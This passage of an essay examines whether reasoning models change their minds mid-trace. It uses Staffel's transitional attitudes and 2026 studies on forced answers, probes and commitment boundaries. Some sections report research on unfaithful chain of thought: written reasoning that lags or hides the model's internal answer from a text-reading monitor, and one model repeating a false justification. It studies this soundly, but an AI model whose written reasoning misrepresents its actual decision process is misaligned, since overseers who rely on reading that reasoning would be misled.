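Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before. Some kinds of failure were so common that about 75% of the failed retries would have matched by chance, so the excess was about 11 percentage points. In one striking case, though, the model o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads on the grounds that it wasn't part of the test, although it is. On its second attempt, it produced the same riddle with the same justification.

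Retrying alone worked about as well as retrying with self-written keywords or instructions, though self-written explanations did somewhat better. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from having another chance rather than from correcting the fault.

For a single trace, the result bears on how models respond to a failed check, since these models did not have to find the failures themselves. It applies only loosely to arithmetic, where a mismatch between 5 and 4 is a much clearer signal than a verdict that a question is unoriginal. The small problem also shows a real repair. The method counts one number twice in each of ten blocks, so its answer must be ten too high, and the correct answer is 40. If the model had tried another number and landed on 40 by chance, it would have done what Weatherhead and colleagues suspect their models of doing.

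### When checks ought to confirm

Most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues studied left the answer unchanged, but that doesn't show that they weren't real tests, since a good check confirms a right answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers and is right 90% of the time. A decisive check raises its confidence by 10 points nine times out of ten and lowers it by 90 points the other time. The average change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, as the martingale property requires, even though most checks confirm the answer.

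But this also means the share of confirmations can't distinguish good checking from bad. Imagine three models that each answer 1,000 problems and then check every answer. Each replaces 80 wrong answers with right ones and keeps all its other answers.

| Model | First answers right | First answers wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Share of all answers confirmed | Share of wrong answers corrected |
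|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 920 | 80 | 80 | 92% | 100% |
| B | 840 | 160 | 80 | 92% | 50% |
| C | 600 | 400 | 80 | 92% | 20% |

All three confirm 92% of their answers, but A catches every mistake and C misses four out of five. The share of wrong first answers that get corrected is therefore more informative than the confirmation rate. It should be reported with the share of right first answers that the model keeps, because a model that switched answers regardless of what its checks showed would also correct some mistakes.

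The two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained did badly on this measure, but a model can score low even if it was testing its answers. For example, a model that tries 1 to 5 and keeps 50 has run a real check that missed the mistake, whereas one that tries 1 to 6 and finds only four numbers has kept 50 despite the result. Both would count as failing to correct a wrong answer, so a researcher would have to read the checks to tell them apart.

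### Dropping a hypothesis

When only four numbers qualify, the model stops favouring 50 and looks for an answer that allows for the overlap. Palmira's account gives a reason to deny that this is a change of mind, because someone who hypothesises an answer "has not yet made up one's mind" about it. If so, the model had no stance on how many numbers qualify when it wrote 50, and the first condition for a change of mind isn't met. Similarly, a detective who clears the main suspect and turns to the next one hasn't changed their mind about who did it if they had never reached a view.

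On the other hand, a hypothesis is not neutral. Palmira says that philosophers who hold opposing hypotheses can "sustain their difference of opinion" while they keep inquiring. If a pupil who favours 50 and a pupil who favours 40 have a difference of opinion, then a pupil who moves from 50 to 40 seems to have changed their opinion. The pupil also has a reason for the move. And Palmira uses "revision" broadly enough to include turning a belief into a hypothesis, so a revision doesn't have to end in a settled view.

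That wide sense also covers suspending judgement, so it can't establish that every revision is a change of mind. The comparison with the two pupils is more persuasive, but their clear disagreement is about which answer is more promising. The detective could likewise say, "I've changed my mind about who to investigate first." When the model drops 50, it redirects its inquiry and shifts an inclination, but it doesn't give up an opinion about how many numbers there are. It first makes up its mind about that when it settles on 40.

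The verdict would be different if the model had believed the answer was 50 when it finished the sum, and began to treat 50 as a hypothesis only when it decided to check. It would then have given up an opinion, and settling on 40 would complete a change of mind. The words "let me test it" could appear in the trace in either case.

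## Is it an attitude that belongs only to unfinished reasoning?

Someone halfway through a problem often has a view about the answer without having concluded anything. Julia Staffel argues that such a view plays a different role from a conclusion and is subject to a different standard of rationality. If "So the answer is 50" in line 3 expresses a view of this kind, the model has a tentative answer after the sum but has not yet reached a conclusion.

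### A detective and a student

In Staffel's main case, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. Then she goes through it more carefully, notices that some of it doesn't fit, and ends up only 2% confident of Fred's guilt and believing that he didn't do it. Her confidence drops without any new evidence, because she understands the evidence she already has better.

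Staffel divides inquiry into collecting evidence and working out what it shows, and calls the second part deliberation. A terminal attitude, such as Fletcher's 2%, is one that a person reaches at the end of a stretch of deliberation. A transitional attitude, such as her 90%, is one that a person holds towards a possible answer to an open question before the deliberation has ended.

A terminal attitude doesn't have to settle the question. In another version of the case, Fletcher looks carefully at her evidence and ends up 50% confident that Fred was framed, and she knows she must go back to the scene to find out. Her 50% confidence is terminal because she has finished assessing the evidence she has.

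An arithmetic problem has no evidence to collect, so Una, the logic student who ran out of time, is closer to the example. She starts out 50% confident that the formula is a tautology, and would end up practically certain if she had time to finish her proof. The 80% confidence she gets from her truth table is transitional, even when time runs out and she has to base her answer on it.

While deliberating about one question, people finish deliberating about others. Fletcher finds filtered cigarette ends at the scene, remembers seeing Fred smoke only filterless ones, and becomes very confident that he didn't drop them. This attitude is terminal because it ends her reasoning about the cigarette ends, though she is still working on the murder. Lines 1 and 2 of the example trace are similar. When the model writes 30, it has finished with the multiples of 2. The 50 is different because it answers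 the question the model is still working on.

### How transitional attitudes behave

Someone who has reached a conclusion usually keeps it until they learn something new or begin to doubt their reasoning, but they can form and drop a transitional attitude without doing either. Staffel calls such attitudes "throwaway" because they record the results so far, which the next step may overturn.

People also avoid revising their other opinions to fit a transitional attitude. Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* explains that revising many opinions would waste effort, since the attitude may not last. People are also reluctant to assert or act on one. If someone asked Fletcher early on who the killer was, she might say that she hadn't worked it out, or that Fred looked plausible but she needed to think more. She might still make sure that Fred couldn't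 destroy evidence, because that would do little harm if he turned out to be innocent.

Staffel presents these as typical differences. A view someone forms near the end of careful reasoning may be steadier than another person's hasty conclusion.

We can test the second difference by interrupting the model after line 3 and asking, as in the earlier test, how many numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. If its attitude to 50 is transitional, it should count those numbers afresh, or at least check its total before subtracting.

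The wording of line 3 fits this reading less well, because someone in Fletcher's position would hedge, but line 3 states its answer flatly. One could reply that Staffel is describing what people tell others, whereas a trace is more like rough paper, on which Una might well write "tautology" beside her truth table before starting the proof. That seems reasonable, but then hedged wording in a trace would also only weakly support this reading.

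### Why not belief?

Staffel holds that degrees of belief and suspended judgement can each be transitional or terminal. Someone can be 80% confident of an answer, or suspend judgement about it, either while still working on the question or when there is nothing left to work out. But describing unfinished reasoning as suspended judgement can miss changes in confidence. Una suspends judgement both before and after the truth table, though her confidence rises from 50% to 80%.

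According to Staffel, outright belief can only be terminal because it settles the question. This claim relies on Friedman's view of belief, which has serious critics. Staffel invites readers who reject that view to use their own account of belief in the framework. Someone who thinks a belief is only a best guess could therefore say that line 3 expresses a transitional belief. The distinction between stages of reasoning would still hold, but it would no longer rule out taking line 3 to express a belief.

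### Is it a new name for something familiar?

Staffel compares transitional attitudes with three others that guide inquiry. Una's 80% confidence isn't an acceptance, because in holding it she doesn't treat the formula as a tautology, and she couldn't have adopted it at will. Endorsement, in Fleisher's sense, differs even more from a transitional attitude, because Fletcher doesn't defend her early view of Fred, build on it or stick to it under pressure.

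A hypothesis is closer to a transitional attitude, since it is also tentative. But it concerns one favoured answer and tends to stay the same while the inquirer tests it. Transitional attitudes cover every answer that is still possible, and they change as the reasoning proceeds. In the invented model from the discussion of guessing, they would include its confidence in each of the four answers, not just its 45% confidence that the answer is 50.

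Staffel allows that someone can hold a transitional attitude together with any of the other three. So the model could have 50 as its hypothesis, or accept 50 because a deadline was near, while its confidence in 50 was still transitional. Una does something like this when she writes down an answer for the purposes of the test while the question is still open for her. Showing that a tentative answer expresses a hypothesis or an acceptance would therefore show that it expresses more than a degree of confidence, but not that the model had no transitional attitude.

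### Rational for the time being

On standard theories of justification, what a person can reasonably conclude depends on all their evidence. Fletcher's evidence pointed to Fred's innocence from the start, so her 90% is unjustified on these theories. The usual Bayesian standard is even stricter in Una's case, because it requires certainty in every logical truth. If we extend it to arithmetic, any confidence in 50 was irrational even before the model started writing.

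But there is something right about Fletcher's first reaction, as Staffel shows with a variation on the case. In it, Fletcher notices how guilty Fred looks and infers that he is only 2% likely to have done it, because she habitually infers the opposite of what the evidence seems to show. She reaches the figure that careful reasoning later supports, but it is a silly figure to adopt at that stage.

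Staffel (2021), in *Pro tem rationality*, proposed a separate standard for attitudes like these. ("Pro tem" means "for the time being".) Staffel's book *Unfinished business* (2025) develops the idea at length, introducing it alongside "pro toto" rationality and giving a chapter to each of its two conditions. As Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* states them, a transitional attitude is pro tem rational when

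1. the person adopts it while using a permissible process for settling the question, and
2. it is suitably attuned to the evidence they have considered so far and to the way they have considered it.

Another version adds that the person must base the attitude on that evidence and on that way of considering it. The definition is a schema, so theories can define "permissible" and "suitably attuned" differently.

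Line 3 meets the first condition, because adding the two lists and then looking for problems is a sensible way to count. It seems to meet the second too, because favouring 50 suits what the model has considered so far, which is the size of each list but not their overlap. The schema doesn't specify, though, whether the model should be 45% or 80% confident. If the model had put 90% on 40 at this point with nothing to support it, it would have been right about the number but irrational by this standard.

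Staffel contrasts Fletcher with Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion and overlooks some of his own evidence that undercuts it. Overlooking it doesn't excuse Tupper, because his belief is a conclusion and has to fit all his evidence. A model that wrote line 3 would share Tupper's fault if it stopped there and submitted 50, but not if it went on to check. The plain training method for reasoning models has a similar effect, since a 50 lowers the reward only if the model submits it.

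### Does each step bring new evidence?

One could object that Fletcher's evidence does change, because noticing that the clues don't fit gives her new evidence. Each of her attitudes would then be the right conclusion from the evidence she had at the time, so every stage would be terminal. In the example, the model would have concluded 50 from the two counts, and line 4 would have given it new evidence.

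The objection is somewhat more appealing when applied to language models, because once the model has written line 4, it computes the next words from that line just as it does from the question.

Staffel replies that the objection leaves no difference between having evidence and seeing what it shows. If the objection were right, Fletcher couldn't truthfully say that she first thought the evidence incriminated Fred and then realized that it didn't. And before she started to think, her evidence wouldn't have supported any answer about the killer, except perhaps a neutral one.

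*Suspension in Inquiry* adds a regress argument. It starts from these claims:

- what a person is justified in believing depends on all their evidence;
- to be justified, they need to see that this evidence supports the belief;
- whatever they see in this way becomes part of their evidence.

Suppose a pupil sees that the question supports the answer 40. By the third claim, this insight joins the pupil's evidence. By the second claim, the pupil must then see that the enlarged evidence supports 40. That insight joins the evidence too, and so on without end. Rejecting either of the first two claims stops the regress, but then new insights can't explain why different attitudes are justified at different stages. Rejecting the third claim means giving up the objection.

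A more modest version holds that only hard-won intermediate results count as new evidence. Staffel answers that sometimes a reasoner needs no intermediate result and only has to consider the right facts together. Line 4 is arguably an example, since anyone who compares the two lists can see that 6 is in both.

The reply works well for the example. The overlap follows from the question, so pointing it out doesn't change which answer the question supports, even though it adds to the text. The reply would be less convincing if the model had run a program mid-trace and the program had printed 40. In that case, the model could have finished its own reasoning before consulting an outside source, as Fletcher does when she returns to the scene.

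### The commitment boundary

The experiments that Scalena and colleagues published in June 2026 come closest to tracking, in a language model, changes in confidence like Fletcher's. Using the method described earlier, they labelled each sentence of a trace a mid-guess (a confident answer that differs from the final one), a final-guess (a confident answer that matches it) or a no-guess (the model's confidence was too low to count). They tested three models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it) on two sets of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions.

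In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, confidence was mostly either near its starting level or near its final level, with little in between. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that raises confidence the most the commitment boundary. In symbols, it is the sentence i for which

p_i − p_(i−1)

is largest. If confidence ran 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.85, 0.90, starting from the forced answer with no trace, the boundary would be the third sentence, with a rise of 0.60. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

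The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace, often after only 13% to 23% of it for the Gemma model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Afterwards, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace, although the models often kept generating text that questioned and rechecked the answer.

Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on the MATH-500 problems went straight from no guess to a final guess. The others first went through one or more mid-guesses, to which the model assigned an average likelihood of 0.69. Traces with mid-guesses were about 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those without.

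The mid-guesses also tended to recur when the model retried a problem. Scalena and colleagues compared pairs of traces, dividing the number of mid-guesses the two shared by the number of distinct mid-guesses across both. If one trace contained 50 and 30 and the other only 50, the score is 1/2. The median score was 0.71. Random sampling alone would not produce that much agreement, so most of these guesses don't look like Woodard's jumping. A partial view of a problem may support the same wrong answer each time, much as Manny's planted evidence would mislead any competent detective. But a model could also repeat a wrong answer out of habit, so the agreement doesn't show that the guesses were pro tem rational.

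Scalena and colleagues then altered selected numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, changing each by 1 to 5. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers before it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of runs in which the model still gave its original answer.

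| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The working before the boundary evidently affects the answer, as one would expect if the model were still using it to find the answer. But the comparison exaggerates how much more it matters than the later text. When the numbers after the boundary were altered, the model could still use the unaltered working before it, whereas in the other condition it had no unaltered copy. The later text also affected the answers, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of them.

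### Is a mid-guess a transitional attitude?

In some respects a mid-guess fits Staffel's description. The model gives it up without receiving new information about the problem, and an average likelihood of 0.69 is a plausible level of confidence partway through reasoning. The method Scalena and colleagues used also fits the theory. It in effect gave the model Una's deadline after every sentence, and a deadline is one of the few things that get people to act on transitional attitudes. Because the model always faced a deadline, the method can't show whether the model would have been reluctant to commit without one.

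The labels don't match Staffel's distinction, however, because they depend on whether an answer lasts rather than on whether the reasoner has finished. Una starts at 50% and would end near 100%, so her threshold would be about 75%. After the truth table she is 80% confident of the answer she will end with, which makes this step a final-guess, although she is still deliberating. Conversely, if a student concluded that a formula was not a tautology, stopped working and later found a mistake, the first conclusion would be a terminal attitude, but Scalena and colleagues' method would label it a mid-guess.

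The results also don't show how often tentative answers in general are transitional, because Scalena and colleagues studied only some of the traces. They left out those in which the model was right without reasoning and those in which the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by less than 50 percentage points. The remaining traces therefore start from a wrong answer and end with the right one, and the mid-guesses in them are mistakes that the model went on to correct. The excluded traces include easier questions, on which the model may have reached a conclusion at once and had nothing left to work out, and questions on which it never corrected its wrong answer.

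Staffel regards it as an open empirical question how minds keep track of whether they have finished deliberating. Scalena and colleagues' probe may help answer that question for models. On gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, it detected the final-guess stage at the boundary or shortly after it 92% of the time, and fired too early 6% of the time. For the Gemma model, the figures were 62% and 16%. The activations therefore carry some information about whether the current answer will last. That information could be a sign that the model has finished deliberating, but the probe may have detected confidence instead. It may even have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, since in these traces the final guesses were right and the mid-guesses were wrong.

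### Running out of room

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to Una's own situation. It gave a model 434 cases in maternal and child health and let it write up to 3,000 tokens on each. In 94 cases the model produced no usable answer, nearly always because it reached the limit while still reasoning. The experimenters' program then closed the reasoning where necessary and had the model give a diagnosis.

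They also used fixed rules to look for diagnoses the model had already declared, with phrases such as "let's go with". They found one in 75 of the 94 unfinished traces. In 67 of those 75, the diagnosis the model gave on request matched the last one it had declared. An earlier version of the model, before reinforcement learning, had 93 failures. They again found a declared diagnosis in 75, and 58 of these matched.

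Una behaves the same way when she writes down the answer her truth table supports. But a model that kept going after reaching a conclusion would also repeat its diagnosis when asked. The mismatches may be more telling, though they don't always mean that the model's view of the case had changed. In one, the model had written "Let's go with Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis" and then answered osteosarcoma, which was correct. In another, it had named a haemorrhage and its cause, and its answer left out only the cause.

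Some of the unfinished traces look more like a failure to stop than like interrupted deliberation. The model declared the same diagnosis at least twice in its last 500 tokens of reasoning in 35 of the 75 unfinished traces, but in only 15 of the 340 that had produced an answer. Allowing more tokens rarely helped, since only 8 of the 102 cases without an answer after 2,000 tokens had one by 3,000. Staffel mentions people who are prone to irrational rumination and so keep reasoning about evidence they have already dealt with. Their attitude is terminal even though they haven't stopped reasoning, and the same may be true of a model that keeps announcing the same diagnosis.

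But repetition isn't a reliable sign of having finished. Adewuyi and colleagues tried taking a diagnosis as soon as the model had declared it twice. The model did so in 91 cases, and in 84 of them the repeated diagnosis matched the final one. The cases came in 217 related pairs, and this method gave the right diagnosis for both cases in 122 pairs, compared with 129 when taking the last declared diagnosis. The model's later revisions were improvements on balance, so at least some diagnoses it had declared twice were still open to correction.

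### Stating an answer and reopening the question

Changing one's mind requires overturning a terminal attitude, so if 50 was transitional, going from 50 to 40 is a step in making up one's mind. Una doesn't change her mind as she goes from 50% to 80% to near certainty. Fletcher doesn't either when she drops from 90% to 2%, although the swing is much larger and she might loosely call it a change of mind. At 90% she would have declined to name Fred as the killer, which is a good reason to deny that she had taken a stance on who did it.

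The verdict on the example therefore depends on whether the model had finished reasoning at line 3. If reasoning ended only at the marker that closes the trace, no model could change its mind within a trace, however firmly it had concluded something early on. Treating the commitment boundary as the first point at which reasoning ends would also rule out earlier conclusions by definition, because the answer after the boundary is the one that lasts.

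Staffel's preliminary answer is that people have finished reasoning when they complete whatever procedure they are using to evaluate the evidence. A less careful student than Una might stop after the truth table. That student would have reached a conclusion, while Una, with the same working on the page, would not.

Finished reasoning can also start again. In one of Staffel's cases, Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill. Claire correctly works out that each owes $25, and she regards the question as settled until she hears that Mallory got $27. The disagreement "unmoors" her conclusion, in Staffel's term, and her attitude becomes transitional again until she has redone the sum. Redoing it could return her to her first conclusion or lead her to change her mind and wrongly agree with Mallory.

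Line 4 can be read either way. If the model's procedure was to add the lists and then look for overlaps, line 4 was the next step and 50 was never a conclusion. If its procedure was to add the lists and answer, it had finished at line 3 with 50 as its conclusion. The overlap then cast doubt on 50, and the model changed its mind by settling on 40.

An experimenter could look for the procedure by giving the model similar problems in which nothing overlaps. For example, 30 of the numbers from 1 to 60 are odd and 15 are divisible by 4, so 45 are one or the other. If the model regularly checked for an overlap here too before answering, the check would seem to be part of how it counts, and its first totals would be transitional. If it usually stopped at 45, that would be some evidence that it had also finished at 50 and then reopened the question. This would be weaker evidence than regular checking,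 because a good procedure might check only where an overlap is likely.

The models that Kang and colleagues studied wrote a lot after giving their first answers, which suggests that they check their answers routinely and that many of those first answers are transitional. But if a model's check could never change its answer, the model had already finished reasoning when it began the check.

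## When the written answer changes, does the answer the model would give change too?

If the model believed at line 3 that the answer was 50, accepted 50 for the task, favoured it as a hypothesis or leaned towards it while still working, an experimenter who stopped it there should have got the answer 50. Stopping it after line 5 should have given 40. If the model would have answered 40 both times, it probably didn't favour 50 in any of these ways at line 3. It could still have been supposing 50, since people can suppose an answer they don't favour.

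To find out, researchers have to compare the answers in the text with forced answers taken at the same points.

### Four combinations

The written answer and the answer the model would give can each change without the other. The table shows how this applies to the example, with small changes to the trace where a case needs them.

| What changes | Answers in the text | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|
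| Both | 50, then 40 | 50 after line 3, 40 after line 5 |
| Neither | 40, then 40 again after a check | 40 throughout |
| Only the text | 50, then 40 | 40 throughout |
| Only the forced answer | 40 | 50 after the two counts, 40 once the overlap is noted |

A trace in which the written answer and the answer the model would give both change is the best candidate for a change of mind, though the model must also have had a stance on 50 and changed it for a reason. If neither answer changes, the model hasn't changed its mind about the answer, even if it repeatedly writes "wait".

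If only the text changes, the written 50 may have been a supposition, a phrase learned in training, or a slip, as when someone says "Tuesday" while thinking of Thursday and then corrects the word. If only the forced answer changes, a list of the written answers would miss the change. People, too, often change their minds without having announced their first view.

Forced answers taken after every line also show when the change happened. In the example, we would expect the forced answer to become 40 after line 4, which states the overlap but not the new total. If it became 40 before line 4, the model might have registered the overlap without writing it down, or the switch might have had some other cause and line 4 might be an explanation added afterwards.

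### How often does each series change?

Written answers rarely change. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. It counted "answer proposals", which are sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. Kang and colleagues also found that most checks leave the answer unchanged. The count of answer proposals leaves out hedged guesses, so a trace that went from "maybe it's 50" to "the answer is 40" would count as having one answer.

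Forced answers change more often, at least on some tasks. Datta and colleagues found that they changed in 32% of queries for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four kinds of task that differ greatly. The table gives their results for this model before and after they smoothed out brief flips.

| Task | Traces with a change | After smoothing | Changes per trace | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
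| Giving a number | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The problem about multiples of 2 and 3 belongs in the second row, where four in five traces contained a change. Traces about choosing a tool almost never contained one, which lowers the average.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that on problems with numerical answers, the forced answer often changes while the text contains only one answer. The studies used different models and questions, so we can't subtract one percentage from the other. But a simple explanation for the gap is that Datta and colleagues start each series with the answer the model gives before any reasoning. A model asked for the count with no working might give 30, then give 50 once the text contained both lists. That would count as a change before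 the text contained any tentative answer.

In most of these early changes, the model is probably forming its first stance rather than changing its mind. It may have given a number before doing any of the sum only because the experimenter demanded one. If so, it doesn't meet the first condition for a change of mind, which is having an earlier stance.

### Could a brief flip be a change of mind?

Many changes in the forced answer are short-lived. Datta and colleagues count a "transient answer flip" when the forced answer changes and then returns to its earlier value within a few steps (three by default). Qwen3-4B's traces on numerical problems contained 3.4 of these flips on average.

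The smoothing rule introduced earlier removes such flips. In symbols, if A_i is the forced answer after step i, the smoothed answer S_i is

S_i = A_i if the last k forced answers are all the same, and S_(i−1) otherwise.

The raw series from the first section, 50, 50, 50, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 40, 40, 40, changes three times. With k set to 3, the smoothed series changes once. It stays at 50 through the isolated 40 and switches to 40 at the eleventh step, when that answer has held for three steps in a row. This is two steps later than the switch in the raw series.

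Datta and colleagues must be right that many of these flips are just instability. On multiple-choice and numerical questions they recorded the most probable answer, so when two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny change in probability can cause a flip. If a model gave the answer "50" a probability of 41% and the answer "40" a probability of 40%, and the two probabilities then swapped, that would count as a flip, but the model's view of the problem would hardly have changed.

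Still, none of the four conditions for a change of mind requires the new stance to last. Suppose a model notices the overlap and would now answer 40. In the next sentence it misreads the question as asking for the combined length of the two lists, and would answer 50 again. Smoothing would delete both changes, though the model made each for a reason, even if the second was a bad one.

The rule can also miss a change that is never reversed. If the forced answers after the five lines of the example were 50, 50, 50, 40 and 40, the smoothed series would end at 50, because the trace stops before 40 has held for three steps. This matters little for Datta and colleagues, who studied long traces to find out when a model could safely stop. They found that a probe could save about 500 tokens per query with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. To decide whether a particular flip was a change of mind, one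 would have to test whether removing the sentence where it occurred prevented the flip.

### Easy recall and hard science

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., March 2026) compared what a model's text revealed with what the model would have answered. It tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option questions from two collections. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

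They took three measures at successive points in each trace:

- the forced answer;
- the output of their probe for the model's final choice;
- the verdict of a monitor, a second language model that read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed to be heading for, if there was one.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer usually matched the final choice from the beginning, while the monitor could not identify it until later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together, particularly for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast between question types was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

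One of their recall questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's output stayed the same throughout. In the table of combinations, this is a case where neither series changes. A tentative answer in such a trace could well express a belief, since the model would have given the same answer at any point. But a reader would be wrong to infer from the repeated weighing of options that the model was wavering between them.

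A change of mind is more plausible on the science questions, where the forced answers do change as the reasoning proceeds. But averages can't distinguish traces that replace a definite wrong answer with the right one from traces that start with only a guess, since either could produce a rising curve.

### Do reversals come with a shift inside the model?

The monitor also marked what Boppana and colleagues call inflection points, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders what it has written. An inflection point needn't replace an answer, since "Hmm, but wait" can introduce a check that leaves the answer unchanged.

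Boppana and colleagues first compared whole traces. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence in its preferred option stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces contained 0.020 reversals per step, while the rest contained about twice as many, at 0.045. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 reversals per step in the steadily confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

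They then tested whether the probe shifts at about the same time as a reversal in the text, as it should if the reversal reflects a change inside the model. They defined a shift as a jump of 20% in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and looked for reversals within ten steps of it. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This link disappeared on the science questions. On recall questions, GPT-OSS showed signs of shifts both before and after reversals. The results also depended heavily on the size of the window and of the jump.

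According to the paper's abstract, reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Neither result supports a claim that strong. Reversals are half as common in the steadily confident traces as in the other group, so many still occur there. The other group also includes any trace where the probe stayed around 60% without a large shift. And the timing results don't reliably link particular reversals to particular shifts.

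Harder questions could explain the first result without any such link, because they would lower the probe's confidence and also give the model more to reconsider. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each answer it proposed, and found a direction in its activations that separated high ratings from low ones. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this direction as it ran. In Qwen 3 32B, steering towards low confidence made the next word about 42 percentage points more likely to be "Wait", "But" or something similar, while steering towards high confidence made it about 22 points less likely.

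So a model may write "Wait" because its confidence is low, whether or not its answer is about to change. Less confident traces would then contain more reversals, but each reversal wouldn't necessarily accompany a shift in the answer, which is what Boppana and colleagues found. Low confidence can't be the full explanation, though, because without steering, the ratings were only weakly correlated with whether the model stopped (0.15, when the highest possible value was about 0.59).

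Some reversals in the written answer do come with a shift in the answer the model would give. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line used a form of the print command that works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1's probe favoured option B, the answer for Python 2, and rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered that the question was about Python 3 and noticed the difference. It corrected its written answer, and the probe moved away from B at about the same point.

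This resembles the example trace. The decisive fact was in the question, but the model overlooked it and changed its answer only when the fact came up in the text. If the 90% reflected a stance on B, this looks like a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues chose this single trace as an illustration, so it shows that the written answer and the probe's prediction can change together, but not how often they do.

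### A new method is not a new answer

A larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, January 2026), instead examined more than a million traces for "reasoning shifts", where a model abandons one strategy for a qualitatively different one mid-trace. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, and counted one only if the text also had a cue such as "wait".

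A model's strategy and its answer can change independently. If the model dropped its sum and listed all the qualifying numbers one by one, that would be a shift in strategy even if it got 50 again. In the example trace, the answer changes, but a strict judge might find no shift, since subtracting the overlap repairs the method without replacing it.

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces and were usually associated with lower accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it combines three kinds of problem, including sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. Over 14% of its traces on those puzzles contained one. On mathematics alone, it was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. On cryptic crosswords, it was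 right more often with a shift (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically clear once d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same clue.

Comparing traces on the same problem also shrank the gap in mathematics, from about 18 percentage points to 8. Much of the original gap therefore arose because shifts were more common on problems the model tended to get wrong. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifting does harm, because a model is more likely to abandon a method when it is already going badly.

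d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also prompted reconsideration themselves. They ran each problem again with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider, and accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt put right 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Some of those changes would have come from any second attempt, but the balance suggests that reconsidering can help even where spontaneous shifts mostly don't.

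They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour and not a mechanism for self-correction. Accuracy is the wrong test of whether a model changed its mind, because someone can change their mind for the worse. The study measured the text and the final result but didn't track forced answers in between, so it can't show whether the model's answer changed when its method did.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

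If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts to write, a different answer midway through the trace can't express the answer it would have given. Several studies from 2026 looked for signs that models already have an answer before they start writing.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five small models' activations just before the reasoning began. The tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a statement about sport was plausible. Given one trace that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", the probes usually identified which was which more than 90% of the time. On logical deduction, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, so the answer there seems to form during the reasoning.

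An early answer may still be open to change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with dots, the answer usually stayed the same. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on one task, spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the models could do that task without reasoning. A person can likewise start a discussion with a firm view and change it by the end.

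Results from forecasting are similar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's usual forecasts with those it gave when forced to answer without reasoning. The two agreed on 67% of test questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in the leading candidate, and raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked at the last moments before an answer appears. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple yes-or-no problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they calculated

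δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where each P is the probability that the model would continue with that verdict. A positive δ favours "yes", and a δ of 2 corresponds to about 88% for "yes" against "no". The preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, in responses that took about 37 to 54 tokens to reach it.

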